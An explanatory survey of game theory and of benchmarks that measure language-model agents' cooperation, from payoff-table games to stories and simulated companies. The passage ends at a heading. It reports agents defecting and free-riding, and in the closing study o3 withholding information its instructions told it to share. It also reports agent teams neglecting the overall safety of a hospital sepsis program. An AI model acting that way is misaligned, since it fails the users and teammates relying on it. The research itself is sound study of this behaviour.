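# Measuring how willing language-model agents are to cooperate

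## What it means for one agent to cooperate with another

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses actions on someone's behalf, such as sending messages, placing orders and running code. Companies and individuals increasingly let their agents deal with other people's agents, and the parties seldom want exactly the same thing. Researchers now try to measure whether the agents cooperate despite these differences. Most of their vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

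Suppose two manufacturers buy the same scarce component from one supplier, and each leaves the ordering to an agent. Each agent can order only what its firm needs this month or add a large reserve. If both order only what they need, the price stays low and both factories run. If only one builds a reserve, its firm has enough components for months and the other runs short. If both build reserves, they bid up the price and tie up money in stock. Both firms want a low price, but each wants the spare components for itself. This is a mixed-motive situation, in which the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

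An agent cooperates in such a situation when it takes the action that raises the group's total, even though doing so sacrifices or risks some of its own payoff. It defects when it takes the action that benefits itself but harms the group. Here the modest order is cooperation and the reserve is defection. Neither is possible in a pure contest like chess, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, but pure contests are rare. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) looked at the 144 distinct games that arise when two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes, and found some common interest in the overwhelming majority.

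### The prisoner's dilemma

Points represent what a month's ordering is worth to each firm. Agent A's points come first in each cell and Agent B's second.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which a prosecutor tempts each of two suspects, held in separate cells, to confess and so convict the other. The payoffs are traditionally called the temptation (5, for a lone defector), the reward (3 each, for two cooperators), the punishment (1 each, for two defectors) and the sucker's payoff (0, for a lone cooperator). Any four numbers that descend in that order produce the dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), some researchers also require the reward to be at least the average of the temptation and the sucker's payoff.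 Here that average is 2.5 and the reward is 3, so two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating.

In a single round, Agent A does not know what Agent B will do. If B cooperates, A gets 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore A's dominant choice, meaning it is better whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Game theorists call a situation a social dilemma when each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate.

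Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. An agent that switched to cooperating against a defector would drop from 1 point to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either agent could raise its score from 3 to 5 by defecting. However, the agents' combined score is highest when both cooperate, at 6 points, compared with 5 if one defects and 2 if both do.

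The public goods game extends the dilemma to larger groups. Each player receives some points and decides how many to put into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all players, whether or not they contributed. If there are four players with 10 points each and the pot doubles, a contributed point becomes two, but only half a point returns to the player who gave it. Each player ends with 20 points if everyone gives everything, and with 10 if nobody gives. If one player gives nothing while the other three give everything, that player ends with 25 and the others with 15 each.

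### Repeated play

A one-shot game has a single round. In a repeated game, the same players meet for several rounds and can respond to one another's earlier moves. The best-known rule for doing so is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 points each. Against a partner that always defects, a tit-for-tat player loses the first round and then defects too, earning 9 points to the partner's 14. Two players that always defect earn only 10 each. But if one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they take turns retaliating from then on, and their average falls from 3 points a round to 2.5.

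What the players should do depends heavily on whether they know when the game will end. If they know that there are exactly ten rounds, the tenth is effectively a one-shot game, since no later round remains in which to reward or punish anyone, and both should defect. Nothing they do in round nine can then change round ten, so they should defect in round nine as well. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. It rests on the strong assumption that each player is certain the other reasons in the same way, and stays certain even after watching the other cooperate for many rounds. If there is a slight chance that the partner will not always defect, it can be rational to cooperate for a while.

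People mostly do not follow this argument when they play. In 1950 the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma one hundred times in a row, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in long games of known length behave much as they do in open-ended games until the last few rounds.

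Backward induction starts from the last round, so it can't be used when the players don't know which round that will be. If every round has a chance *p* of being followed by another, and the partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever, cooperating throughout earns an expected 3/(1 − *p*) points with the payoffs above. Defecting at once earns 5, then 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation therefore does at least as well whenever *p* is one half or more. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) warn against relying too heavily on repetition to sustain cooperation, because repeated games have many equilibria, including constant defection, and some games, such as a nuclear war, happen only once.

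Anyone who tests a language model this way has to report the number of rounds and whether the model knew it, because a model that defects throughout a ten-round game may simply be playing the textbook solution.

### Obedience, kindness and coordination

An ordering agent that builds a reserve because its firm told it to secure supply at any price is defecting by following instructions. It would also have followed an instruction to order modestly, and would then have cooperated. In either case, an observer learns more about the instruction than about the agent.

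Cooperation does not require kindness. The philosopher David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Each would profit from the other's help, but neither feels any kindness for the other, and both lose their harvests. Hume says they lack "mutual confidence and security", which two farmers who expected to meet every autumn could have without growing fonder of each other. Kindness can also occur where there is nothing to cooperate about. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the division. A generous split gives the other player more money but does not change the total.

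Coordination is the problem of choosing the same thing as one's partner when no one gains by defecting. Suppose two friends want to go to a concert together. One prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky, but each would rather go to the other's choice together than to their own alone. They have to settle on one of two good outcomes. A model can handle either cooperation or coordination and fail at the other. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had three OpenAI models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, play ten-round games with one another and with simple fixed strategies. The models scored well in games of the prisoner's dilemma family and poorly in games like the concert problem, where GPT-4 failed to coordinate with a partner that alternated between the two options. But the score counted a model's own points, and GPT-4 earned its points in the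 prisoner's dilemma largely by defecting, since it never cooperated again after its partner defected once.

### Capability and propensity

GPT-4's refusal to resume cooperation could have had two quite different causes. Perhaps the model failed to see that its partner had gone back to cooperating, or perhaps it saw this and defected anyway. Akata and colleagues checked by telling GPT-4 in advance that the partner would defect once and cooperate ever after. GPT-4 defected in every round. When they told it instead that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it began cooperating again in round three. So the model was able to return to cooperation, and a sentence of context changed whether it did. (The game had a known length, so its defections were also what backward induction recommends.)

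Researchers describe this difference as one between capability, which is what an agent is able to do, and propensity, which is what it tends to do. *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in this field, gives the example of an agent that is able to deceive but seldom does. The foundation lists altruism, trustworthiness and exploitability (how much a partner can gain at an agent's expense by taking advantage of its cooperation) as separate properties, all of which can affect how an encounter turns out. It is also wary of cooperation that comes from incompetence. An agent that cooperates only because it fails to notice that it would gain by defecting will look cooperative in a test, but a more capable successor may not.

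### Agents with different users

An agent is aligned with its user when it pursues what that user intends. Aligning every agent would not be enough to make them cooperate. If each of the two ordering agents were perfectly loyal to its own firm, every number in the table would stay the same. Dafoe and colleagues describe alignment as a "vertical" problem, between an agent and the person it serves, and cooperation as a "horizontal" one, between several people or organisations whose preferences all count. Market pressure favours agents that are loyal to their users. In *Cooperative Agents*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online course, students imagine choosing between an assistant that always puts the common good first and one that puts its owner first. The unit suggests that most people and companies would probably choose the one that bargains for them.

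Even tiny differences between agents' interests can lead to very bad outcomes for all of them. In an example from Conitzer and Oesterheld, two agents jointly provide a service, and each picks a quality level from 0 to 7 for its part. The service is only as good as its weaker part. Each agent receives the service's quality in points. The agent that chose the lower level also gets a 4-point bonus, which the two split if they chose the same level. If both choose 7, each gets 9 points, but an agent that drops to 6 while the other stays at 7 gets 10. Whenever both are at the same level above 0, either can gain one point by going one level lower. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, which gives them 2 points each. A longer quality scale can bring the agents' interests arbitrarily close together, but they still end up with the worst outcome available.

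Recent experiments found that teams of agents can do worse than a single agent even when their interests don't conflict. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Anthropic models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions set one goal for catching cases and another for holding down costs, and no program could meet both. Either a single agent or a team of nine copies of the same model, one managing and eight coding, wrote the program. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6 the difference was about one point, and on another task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model. Much of the shortfall arose because agents focused on their own module and left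 the safety of the whole program to others. The agents on each team shared the same goals and user, so the results don't measure how rival firms' agents would treat each other. They do show that a model that behaves well alone may not do so in a group, and that the size of the decline is hard to predict from one task to the next.

### From Axelrod's tournaments to language models

Computer programs were playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma long before language models existed. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit strategies as programs and ran them against one another in a round-robin tournament. Tit-for-tat, among the shortest entries, came first. Axelrod published the results and invited new entries, and tit-for-tat won again. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner in an individual match, but it earned the highest total by eliciting long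 runs of mutual cooperation from many different partners. Its success depended on the other entries, because in a field of constant defectors it would have had no one to cooperate with.

AI research instead focused largely on games such as chess, Go and poker. When Dafoe and colleagues set out a programme for "cooperative AI" in 2020, they found that 10 to 15 percent of machine learning's citations of multi-agent papers went to work on purely conflicting interests, compared with 2 percent in economics. They urged a shift towards mixed-motive problems and named four things that cooperation draws on: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments they can believe, and building institutions such as norms and contracts.

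Tests of language models followed within a few years. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, replaced payoff tables with short stories about firms, rulers and friends. A story counted as a prisoner's dilemma if it had three properties:

- both parties prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection;
- each prefers to defect whatever the other does;
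- the advantage one party gets by defecting comes at the other's cost.

Writing such stories was hard. The researchers rejected 34 of the 80 stories by paid writers, often because they described a different game. They also had a language model write stories and hired contractors to check them, then found fault with the contractors' verdicts on 85 percent of a sample of the prisoner's dilemmas. About three quarters of the prisoner's dilemmas in the final set of 786 scenarios came from the machine-written batch, so the scores on them deserve some caution.

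Among the versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, larger models chose the cooperative option more often than smaller ones. Whether the story described a single meeting or an endless series made no significant difference, although it should matter a great deal to a player who follows the incentives. Telling the largest model to think like a game theorist sharply reduced its cooperation. The models seem to have been matching a familiar idea of fair dealing, and a few words in the prompt could make them match a different idea instead.

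*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) adapts the board game Diplomacy, in which seven powers negotiate and fight over territories called supply centres until one of them wins. In the adapted version, the game ends after a fixed number of years and has no single winner. Each year a player earns points equal to its supply centres minus its military units, so everyone can prosper by disarming, but players are also tempted to attack disarmed neighbours. The researchers had seven copies of a model play together and multiplied the players' points, so one player's very low score would greatly reduce the group's result. GPT-4 did best, while several other models did no better than random moves.

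The researchers said they were measuring "cooperative capabilities". But a model can score well either by bargaining skilfully or by disarming out of habit, and it is impossible to tell which from games among copies of one model. When the researchers added one player programmed to wait until the others had disarmed and then attack, it gained at their expense, and the models kept attributing peaceful motives to it long after the invasions had begun.

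## The situations agents are tested in, and how much they cooperate

Tests of cooperation range from a bare payoff table to a simulated social scene with a narrator. A payoff table shows which choice is cooperative and how much the agent gives up by making it, but agents in real use rarely receive one. A story about rival armies or striking workers is closer to real use, though a model may interpret the incentives differently from how the story's author intended. The format greatly affects the results, and the same model can cooperate in most of its decisions in one test and in almost none in another.

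### Ten rounds with a payoff table

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tests 25 models from seven developers on 38 classic games. It covers 51,906 complete matches and 826,990 decisions. Ten of the games measure cooperation. They include four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games, a game about a shared resource, and one in which diners split a restaurant bill equally whatever each of them orders. The other 28 cover coordination, fairness, trust, bargaining, auctions, risk and "strategic depth", meaning how many steps of other players' reasoning a model takes into account.

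Each prompt described the rules and payoffs in words, stated the number of rounds (ten in most games), listed the moves so far and asked for a choice. The options had neutral labels such as J and F, which Affonso shuffled so that a preference for a letter would not be mistaken for a preference for cooperating. A model's cooperation rate is the share of rounds in which it took the cooperative action, averaged over the ten games and all its partners.

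Sixteen of the models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other, copies of themselves and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, with five trials for each combination of game and partner. Nine stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played only the fixed strategies, with one trial per combination. These nine account for fewer than 4,000 of the 51,906 trials, so their scores are much less precise.

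Cooperation rates ran from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate in about 37 percent of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, according to a meta-analysis that Affonso cites, although a single round gives them less reason to cooperate than ten rounds would. The models were much more alike on other measures. Affonso reports a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth. The same calculation on the 25 cooperation rates gives about 0.5.

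Affonso also describes a 48-fold range in cooperation, but that ratio depends heavily on GPT-5 Nano, whose cooperation was very close to zero. Without that model, the range would be 11-fold. The basic contrast holds either way. Affonso's explanation is that all the models learned strategy from much the same mathematical and logical texts, while each developer's later training shaped how cooperative its models became. This fits the results, but the study only observed finished models, so it could not test the explanation.

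Some of the ten games are also doubtful measures of cooperation. In the "harsh" prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 7 points and the other player gets 0, while two cooperators get 3 each. Two players who took turns defecting would therefore average 3.5 points each, more than if they always cooperated. In the shared-resource game, players keep whatever they harvest unless the total exceeds 70 units, in which case everyone gets nothing. Affonso names a harvest "well below" 70 as the best outcome for the group, but the group's total is highest at exactly 70. Such flaws are a reason not to read much into a gap of five percentage points between models, though they can't produce a gap of 70.

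### Changes between model versions

Affonso found that cooperation fell with each generation of OpenAI's small models and rose with each generation of Google's Flash models. The table lists the models in each product line from older to newer.

| Model | Cooperation rate | 95% interval | Partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | 47.1–53.4 | Models and fixed strategies |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% | 34.9–42.0 | Models and fixed strategies |
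| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 5.3–7.4 | Models and fixed strategies |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 7.6–9.1 | Models and fixed strategies |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 26.0–31.0 | Models and fixed strategies |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 53.8–59.7 | Models and fixed strategies |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 45.2–62.2 | Fixed strategies only |
| GPT-5.3 | 23.0% | 17.0–29.0 | Fixed strategies only |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% | 39.8–57.0 | Fixed strategies only |
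| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 47.3–65.1 | Fixed strategies only |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7% | 25.6–45.9 | Fixed strategies only |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.4% | 62.3–78.6 | Fixed strategies only |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 63.8–79.3 | Fixed strategies only |

The trends among the small models are hard to dismiss because each model had hundreds of cooperation trials against the same set of partners, but the larger models do not show the same trends. GPT-5.4 was about twice as cooperative as GPT-5.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was much less cooperative than Gemini 3 Pro. In both cases the intervals do not overlap, even though each model had fewer than a hundred cooperation trials. Cooperation probably varies irregularly between versions, rather than falling steadily in one company's models and rising in another's.

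Affonso calls the developer the main predictor of how much a model cooperates. The developer predicts cooperation well for Anthropic's four larger models, which all fall between 69.0 and 71.5 percent, but poorly for OpenAI's eight models, which range from 1.5 to 53.7 percent.

Affonso rightly warns that a company could get a much less cooperative agent by replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini. By the paper's figures, defection would rise from about 50 percent of decisions to about 94 percent. That is enough to ruin a working relationship with a supplier, and ordinary capability benchmarks would not reveal the change beforehand. But Affonso overstates the increase by saying that the new agent would defect 33 times as often. The defection rate would less than double, and the 33 comes from dividing GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate by that of GPT-5 Nano, a different and smaller model.

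The newest models in the study are Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose developers have since released successors. The scores vary so much that they are a poor guide to how those successors behave.

### One round with a payoff table

In a ten-round game, a model may cooperate now to get cooperation later. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models cooperate without that incentive. It had six models play four social dilemmas for a single round each, in every possible pairing or trio, and ran every combination three times. The paper mainly tested rules that might bring cooperation about, such as enforceable contracts, and used these games as a baseline without such rules.

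The games were a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and a traveler's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to make a further investment in the other, who decides whether to share the returns. The traveler's dilemma works like Conitzer and Oesterheld's example of two agents choosing quality levels. Two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5, and each gains by slightly undercutting the other, which drives both prices down to $2.

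The prompt told each model that its objective was to maximise its total points. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash (tested with and without reasoning) almost always defected, and in most cases they defected every time. GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, was the exception and cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it withheld its contribution in about 80 percent of decisions.

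Tewolde and colleagues put the payoffs from all four games on one scale, where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The six models averaged 0.07. GPT-4o averaged −0.13, so it would have done better by defecting like the rest. Apart from a few responses by Gemini 3 Flash, none of the models' written explanations mentioned trust or the good of the group.

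### Shared resources and moral stakes

Unlike these two experiments, an earlier simulation called GovSim lets the players talk and has a resource that carries over from one round to the next. Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced it in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent decides how much to catch, and then the agents discuss the situation. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If the lake starts full and the agents take 50 tons a month in total, or 10 tons each, it will be full again the next month. If they regularly take more, the stock shrinks until it collapses.

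GovSim's main score was the share of runs in which the resource survived for a full year. Even with the best model, it survived in fewer than 54 percent of runs, and most models did far worse. The researchers attributed many of the failures to the models not working out how their catches would affect the lake over time. Asking the agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did made the resource last longer. A low score can therefore come from greed or from bad planning. These results are for 2024 models, but a low score from a newer model would be ambiguous in the same way.

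In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) present MoralSim, which sets the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game in three moral contexts where the more profitable action is also the wrong one. They counted how often each model did the right thing, and none did so consistently. Behaviour varied with the game, the moral context, the opponent's actions and whether the agent's own survival was at risk.

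The results are useful for judging whether a moral rule can outweigh a payoff, but less useful for judging willingness to cooperate. A model that keeps a promise in such a story may be following a rule about promises, and might defect against the same partner if the story contained no promise.

### Open-ended scenes

Concordia is a simulation program in which agents act by describing in ordinary language what they try to do. A language model acting as game master decides what happens and reports it back to them. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest based on the program at NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference. The contest had five kinds of scene: choosing a pub, haggling, forming a state, organising collective action by workers, and taking part in a reality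 show.

The organisers wanted to find agents that could cooperate with strangers in unfamiliar surroundings. They let contestants practise on published scenes but judged them on scenes held back from publication. They also varied how many copies of an entry took part. In "resident" mode, most of the group were copies of the entry and a minority followed some other strategy, which could test whether the entry kept cooperating when a few others defected. In "visitor" mode, the entry was in the minority and had to work out the group's customs. The other characters might be naive altruists, stubborn types or people who cooperated only on certain conditions.

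An entry scored well when a large share of the group cooperated. The organisers turned these scores into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, and then had the top five entries play one another. Some agents had moderate success in negotiation but did much worse in scenes where they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. Smith and colleagues report this weakness as one of their main findings.

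Persuading a reluctant group is a useful skill for a cooperative agent, and a payoff table with two choices cannot measure it. But an agent that fails to persuade anyone may still have been willing to cooperate. The contest also reveals little about differences between language models, because the organisers provided the model so that nobody could win by paying for a stronger one. Contestants wrote only the code around it, such as the parts that handle memory and calculation.

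### High-stakes stories

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, kept the simple structure of a two-option game but put it inside a realistic story. They started from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 ways AI could cause harm. GPT-5.1 picked out 604 entries that involved several parties making strategic choices, matched each one to suitable games and wrote 1,816 scenarios. It then graded the scenarios on realism and whether they had the intended structure, and the researchers kept 1,535.

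In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or deploy them, while a rival state faces the same choice. If both accept limits, they keep rough parity at lower risk. A state that accepts limits alone loses its military position, and if both deploy, they enter a dangerous arms race. This is a prisoner's dilemma, although the text contains no numbers or game-theory terms. The model must recommend an action. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended deployment and Claude Opus 4.5 recommended limits.

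The benchmark includes 490 prisoner's dilemmas and five other games. Two of them need a brief explanation:

- In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is the worst result for both.
- In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone catches nothing.

Each of 15 models advised both sides of every story. The score is the share of stories in which the two recommendations together produced the highest total payoff.

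The average score was 61 percent across all the games. It was 77 percent in chicken, 57 percent in the stag hunt and 47 percent in the prisoner's dilemma, where a model scored only if it recommended cooperation to both sides. Tossing a coin for each side would score 25 percent there. Individual models ranged from 2 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. Models that were stronger by the usual standards did not reliably score higher. When different models advised the two sides, scores were 6 points lower on average, and most of the drop came from the most cooperative models.

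GPT-5.1 wrote the stories, graded them and then took the test. This is a little worrying, but the model does not seem to have benefited, as its 44 percent in the prisoner's dilemma was slightly below average. Two human annotators read 30 of the stories and agreed on which game 26 of them described. Chan and colleagues had much more trouble with their story writers in 2023. A bigger limitation is that the models were advising someone else. A model that recommends restraint to a minister might act differently as a purchasing agent with its own orders to carry out.

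### Why the same model gets different scores

Seven models appear in both Affonso's ten-round games and the prisoner's dilemma stories of Cobben and colleagues. The two scores measure slightly different things. Affonso's is the share of a model's decisions that were cooperative across ten games. The score from Cobben and colleagues counts a story only if the model cooperated on both sides, so the model's share of cooperative decisions in the stories is at least as high as the figure in the table.

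| Model | Ten-round games with payoffs | Single prisoner's dilemma stories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 84% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6% | 66% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 49% |

The two Claude models score high in both tests, but the other five rank in a different order in each. Gemini 3 Pro looks like a far better partner than GPT-5 Nano in Affonso's results, but a far worse one in the stories.

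Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also played CoopEval's single-round games, where they almost always defected. So the contrast between Affonso's high scores and CoopEval's near-universal defection must come from differences in the tests rather than in the models tested.

Much of the variation in cooperation comes from the number of rounds. Tewolde and colleagues also ran their four games repeatedly, with an 80 percent chance of another round each time. With the same models and the same instruction to maximise points, the average score rose from 0.07 to 0.59. Similarly, Affonso found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in every opening round, when nine more were to come, but in only 32 percent of final rounds. Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in a final round. These models apparently respond to the prospect of future dealings much as people do, even where backward induction implies they should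 not cooperate.

The goal given in the prompt probably matters too. CoopEval's prompts told the models to maximise their own points, so a model that defected in a single round was following its instructions. The sample prompt that Affonso prints sets no goal, so each model had to supply one. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and gave models only the payoffs, about 91 percent of the prisoner's dilemmas ended in mutual defection, so a single round of bare numbers may be enough to produce defection under many kinds of instruction. It is hard to say how much difference the goal made, because none of the three studies varied it separately from the number of rounds. Affonso planned to vary the goal but did not do so at scale.

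A model's partners affect its cooperation rate only when it has information about their earlier moves. In a single round it has none, so a different mix of partners would change its payoff but not its choice. Over ten rounds, most models cooperate far more often after a partner has cooperated than after it has defected, so a model with more cooperative partners will have a higher cooperation rate. This complicates one of Affonso's comparisons. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated about 30 percentage points more than the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5, which Affonso takes as a sign that Anthropic's more capable models are more cooperative. But Opus 4.6 played only fixed strategies, which had cooperated in 72 percent of the rounds it responded to. Haiku 4.5 also played models such as GPT-5 Nano, and its partners had cooperated in only 50 percent.

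Affonso's figures allow a rough correction for how often each model's partners cooperated. After the first round, Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 37 percent of the time and Opus 4.6 about 68 percent. If Haiku 4.5 had responded to its partners' moves in the same way but had partners as cooperative as those of Opus 4.6, it would have cooperated about 51 percent of the time, closing nearly half of the gap. This correction somewhat favors Haiku 4.5, because tit-for-tat cooperates with players that cooperate, so Opus 4.6's partners cooperated more partly because Opus 4.6 did.

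A single cooperation rate therefore means little without a description of the test. For example, two firms' ordering agents would deal with each other every month, each instructed to serve its own firm. CoopEval's repeated games resemble that situation more than its single-round games do, and more than a ten-round game in which the agent has no assigned goal.

### Whether reasoning makes models less cooperative

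Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Two papers from 2025 reported that this makes them less cooperative. Li and Shirado, in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed in language models*, found this when they compared models with and without reasoning in a set of economic games. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 tended to free-ride in a public goods game, while some conventional models kept up high levels of cooperation. The effect is plausible because defection is the dominant choice in these games, and longer reasoning is more likely to reach that conclusion.

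Tewolde and colleagues argue that the pattern has since changed, because in their single-round games the recent models defected whether or not they were reasoning models. They speculate that developers now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models. Their evidence for the change is limited, because they asked every model except one version of Gemini 3 Flash to think step by step before choosing, so only that version answered without reasoning. Nearly all the recent models were also already defecting every time, so reasoning could not have made them less cooperative.

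In Affonso's games, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 39.8 percent of decisions without extended thinking and 39.3 percent with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 28.5 percent without it and 26.5 percent with it. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. If reasoning itself made models selfish, both models should have cooperated clearly less with extended thinking. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated more than its conventional model V3, at 36.6 percent against 31.0 percent, although the two differ in more than whether they reason.

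The older finding may still hold for some OpenAI models. GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano were the least cooperative models in Affonso's study, and OpenAI built both as reasoning models, although Affonso lists them as standard ones. But OpenAI also changed other things between GPT-4o Mini and these models, so reasoning may not explain their low cooperation.

The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than its length. Cobben and colleagues used another model to sort 12,255 written chains of reasoning from four models by the kinds of argument they contained. Arguments about maximising one's own payoff were 27 percentage points more common when the outcome was bad for the group, and arguments about total welfare were 21 points more common when it was good. One of the four models, Claude Opus 4.5, cooperated in 98 percent of the prisoner's dilemma stories, so a model can reason in writing and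 still cooperate very often. The correlation does not establish that the arguments produced the choices, because a model could choose first and then write a justification.

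## Telling unwillingness to cooperate from inability

A low group score, as in GovSim, can come from inability as well as unwillingness, and a high cooperation rate can come from not understanding the payoffs. One way to separate willingness from ability is to test agents when helping requires no sacrifice. If an agent still doesn't help, avoiding a loss can't be the reason. Cooperation in the strict sense does require a sacrifice, so these tests supplement social dilemmas but don't replace them.

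### Sharing information at no cost

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) had ten agents running the same model work in an imaginary company for twenty rounds. The company has 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales figures, and each agent starts with its own set. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four pieces, most of which other agents hold. A public directory lists who holds what. On its turn, an agent can ask for pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks any number of times. An agent earns $10,000 for each finished task it submits, and then receives a new one.

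An agent that sends a piece keeps its own copy and neither gains nor loses revenue by sending it. But the prompt tells every agent to cooperate with the others to maximise the whole system's revenue, so an agent that follows its instructions should send whatever others ask for.

To find the best achievable result, called the perfect-play ceiling, the researchers wrote a simple program that requests every missing piece, answers every request truthfully and submits each task as soon as it is complete. An agent that requests pieces in one round can submit both its tasks in the next, so it averages one task per round, or 200 tasks for ten agents over twenty rounds. The program averaged 204 because copies of the pieces spread, so agents more and more often already had what they needed.

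The researchers tested eight models, with five runs each. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed the most tasks, 161, and GPT-4.1-mini the fewest, 12. OpenAI's o3 completed only 34, while o3-mini, a smaller and weaker model, completed 103. The correlation between tasks completed and rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers, was 0.16, but eight models are too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship in either direction. The result is a good reason not to assume that a stronger model will be a better teammate, but it doesn't show that stronger models are generally worse.

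### Automating half of the exchange

A low total could mean that agents failed to ask for information, to send it, or to submit their tasks. Yadav and colleagues therefore ran the test twice more, each time with software doing part of the work.

With automatic requests, the software sends a request for every missing piece to every listed holder, and the agents decide whether to answer. A low total should then mean that agents are withholding information, since none of them can fail by forgetting to ask. With automatic replies, the software truthfully answers every request an agent makes, so agents can't withhold anything. In that case, a low total should mean that they are asking for the wrong pieces or not submitting their tasks.

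The table gives tasks completed as a share of the perfect-play ceiling.

| Model | No automation | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
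| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

With automatic replies, o3 reached 94.9 percent, so it could ask for information and submit tasks. It scored only 15.2 percent with automatic requests, slightly below its original score. The researchers conclude that o3 could do the work but would not share information.

Claude Sonnet 4 shared readily, reaching 90.7 percent when the software made the requests. It reached 80.3 percent when the software answered them, so part of its original shortfall came from not asking for everything it needed. GPT-4.1-mini reached only 14.4 percent even when it was certain to get every piece it asked for. Its main problem was inability. Without automation, it submitted only 11 percent of the tasks for which it had all four pieces.

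The total score alone can make a willing agent look uncooperative, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is the best example. It shared almost as readily as Claude Sonnet 4, but its original score was only 30.5 percent because it was bad at getting what it needed from others.

### What the agents wrote about withholding

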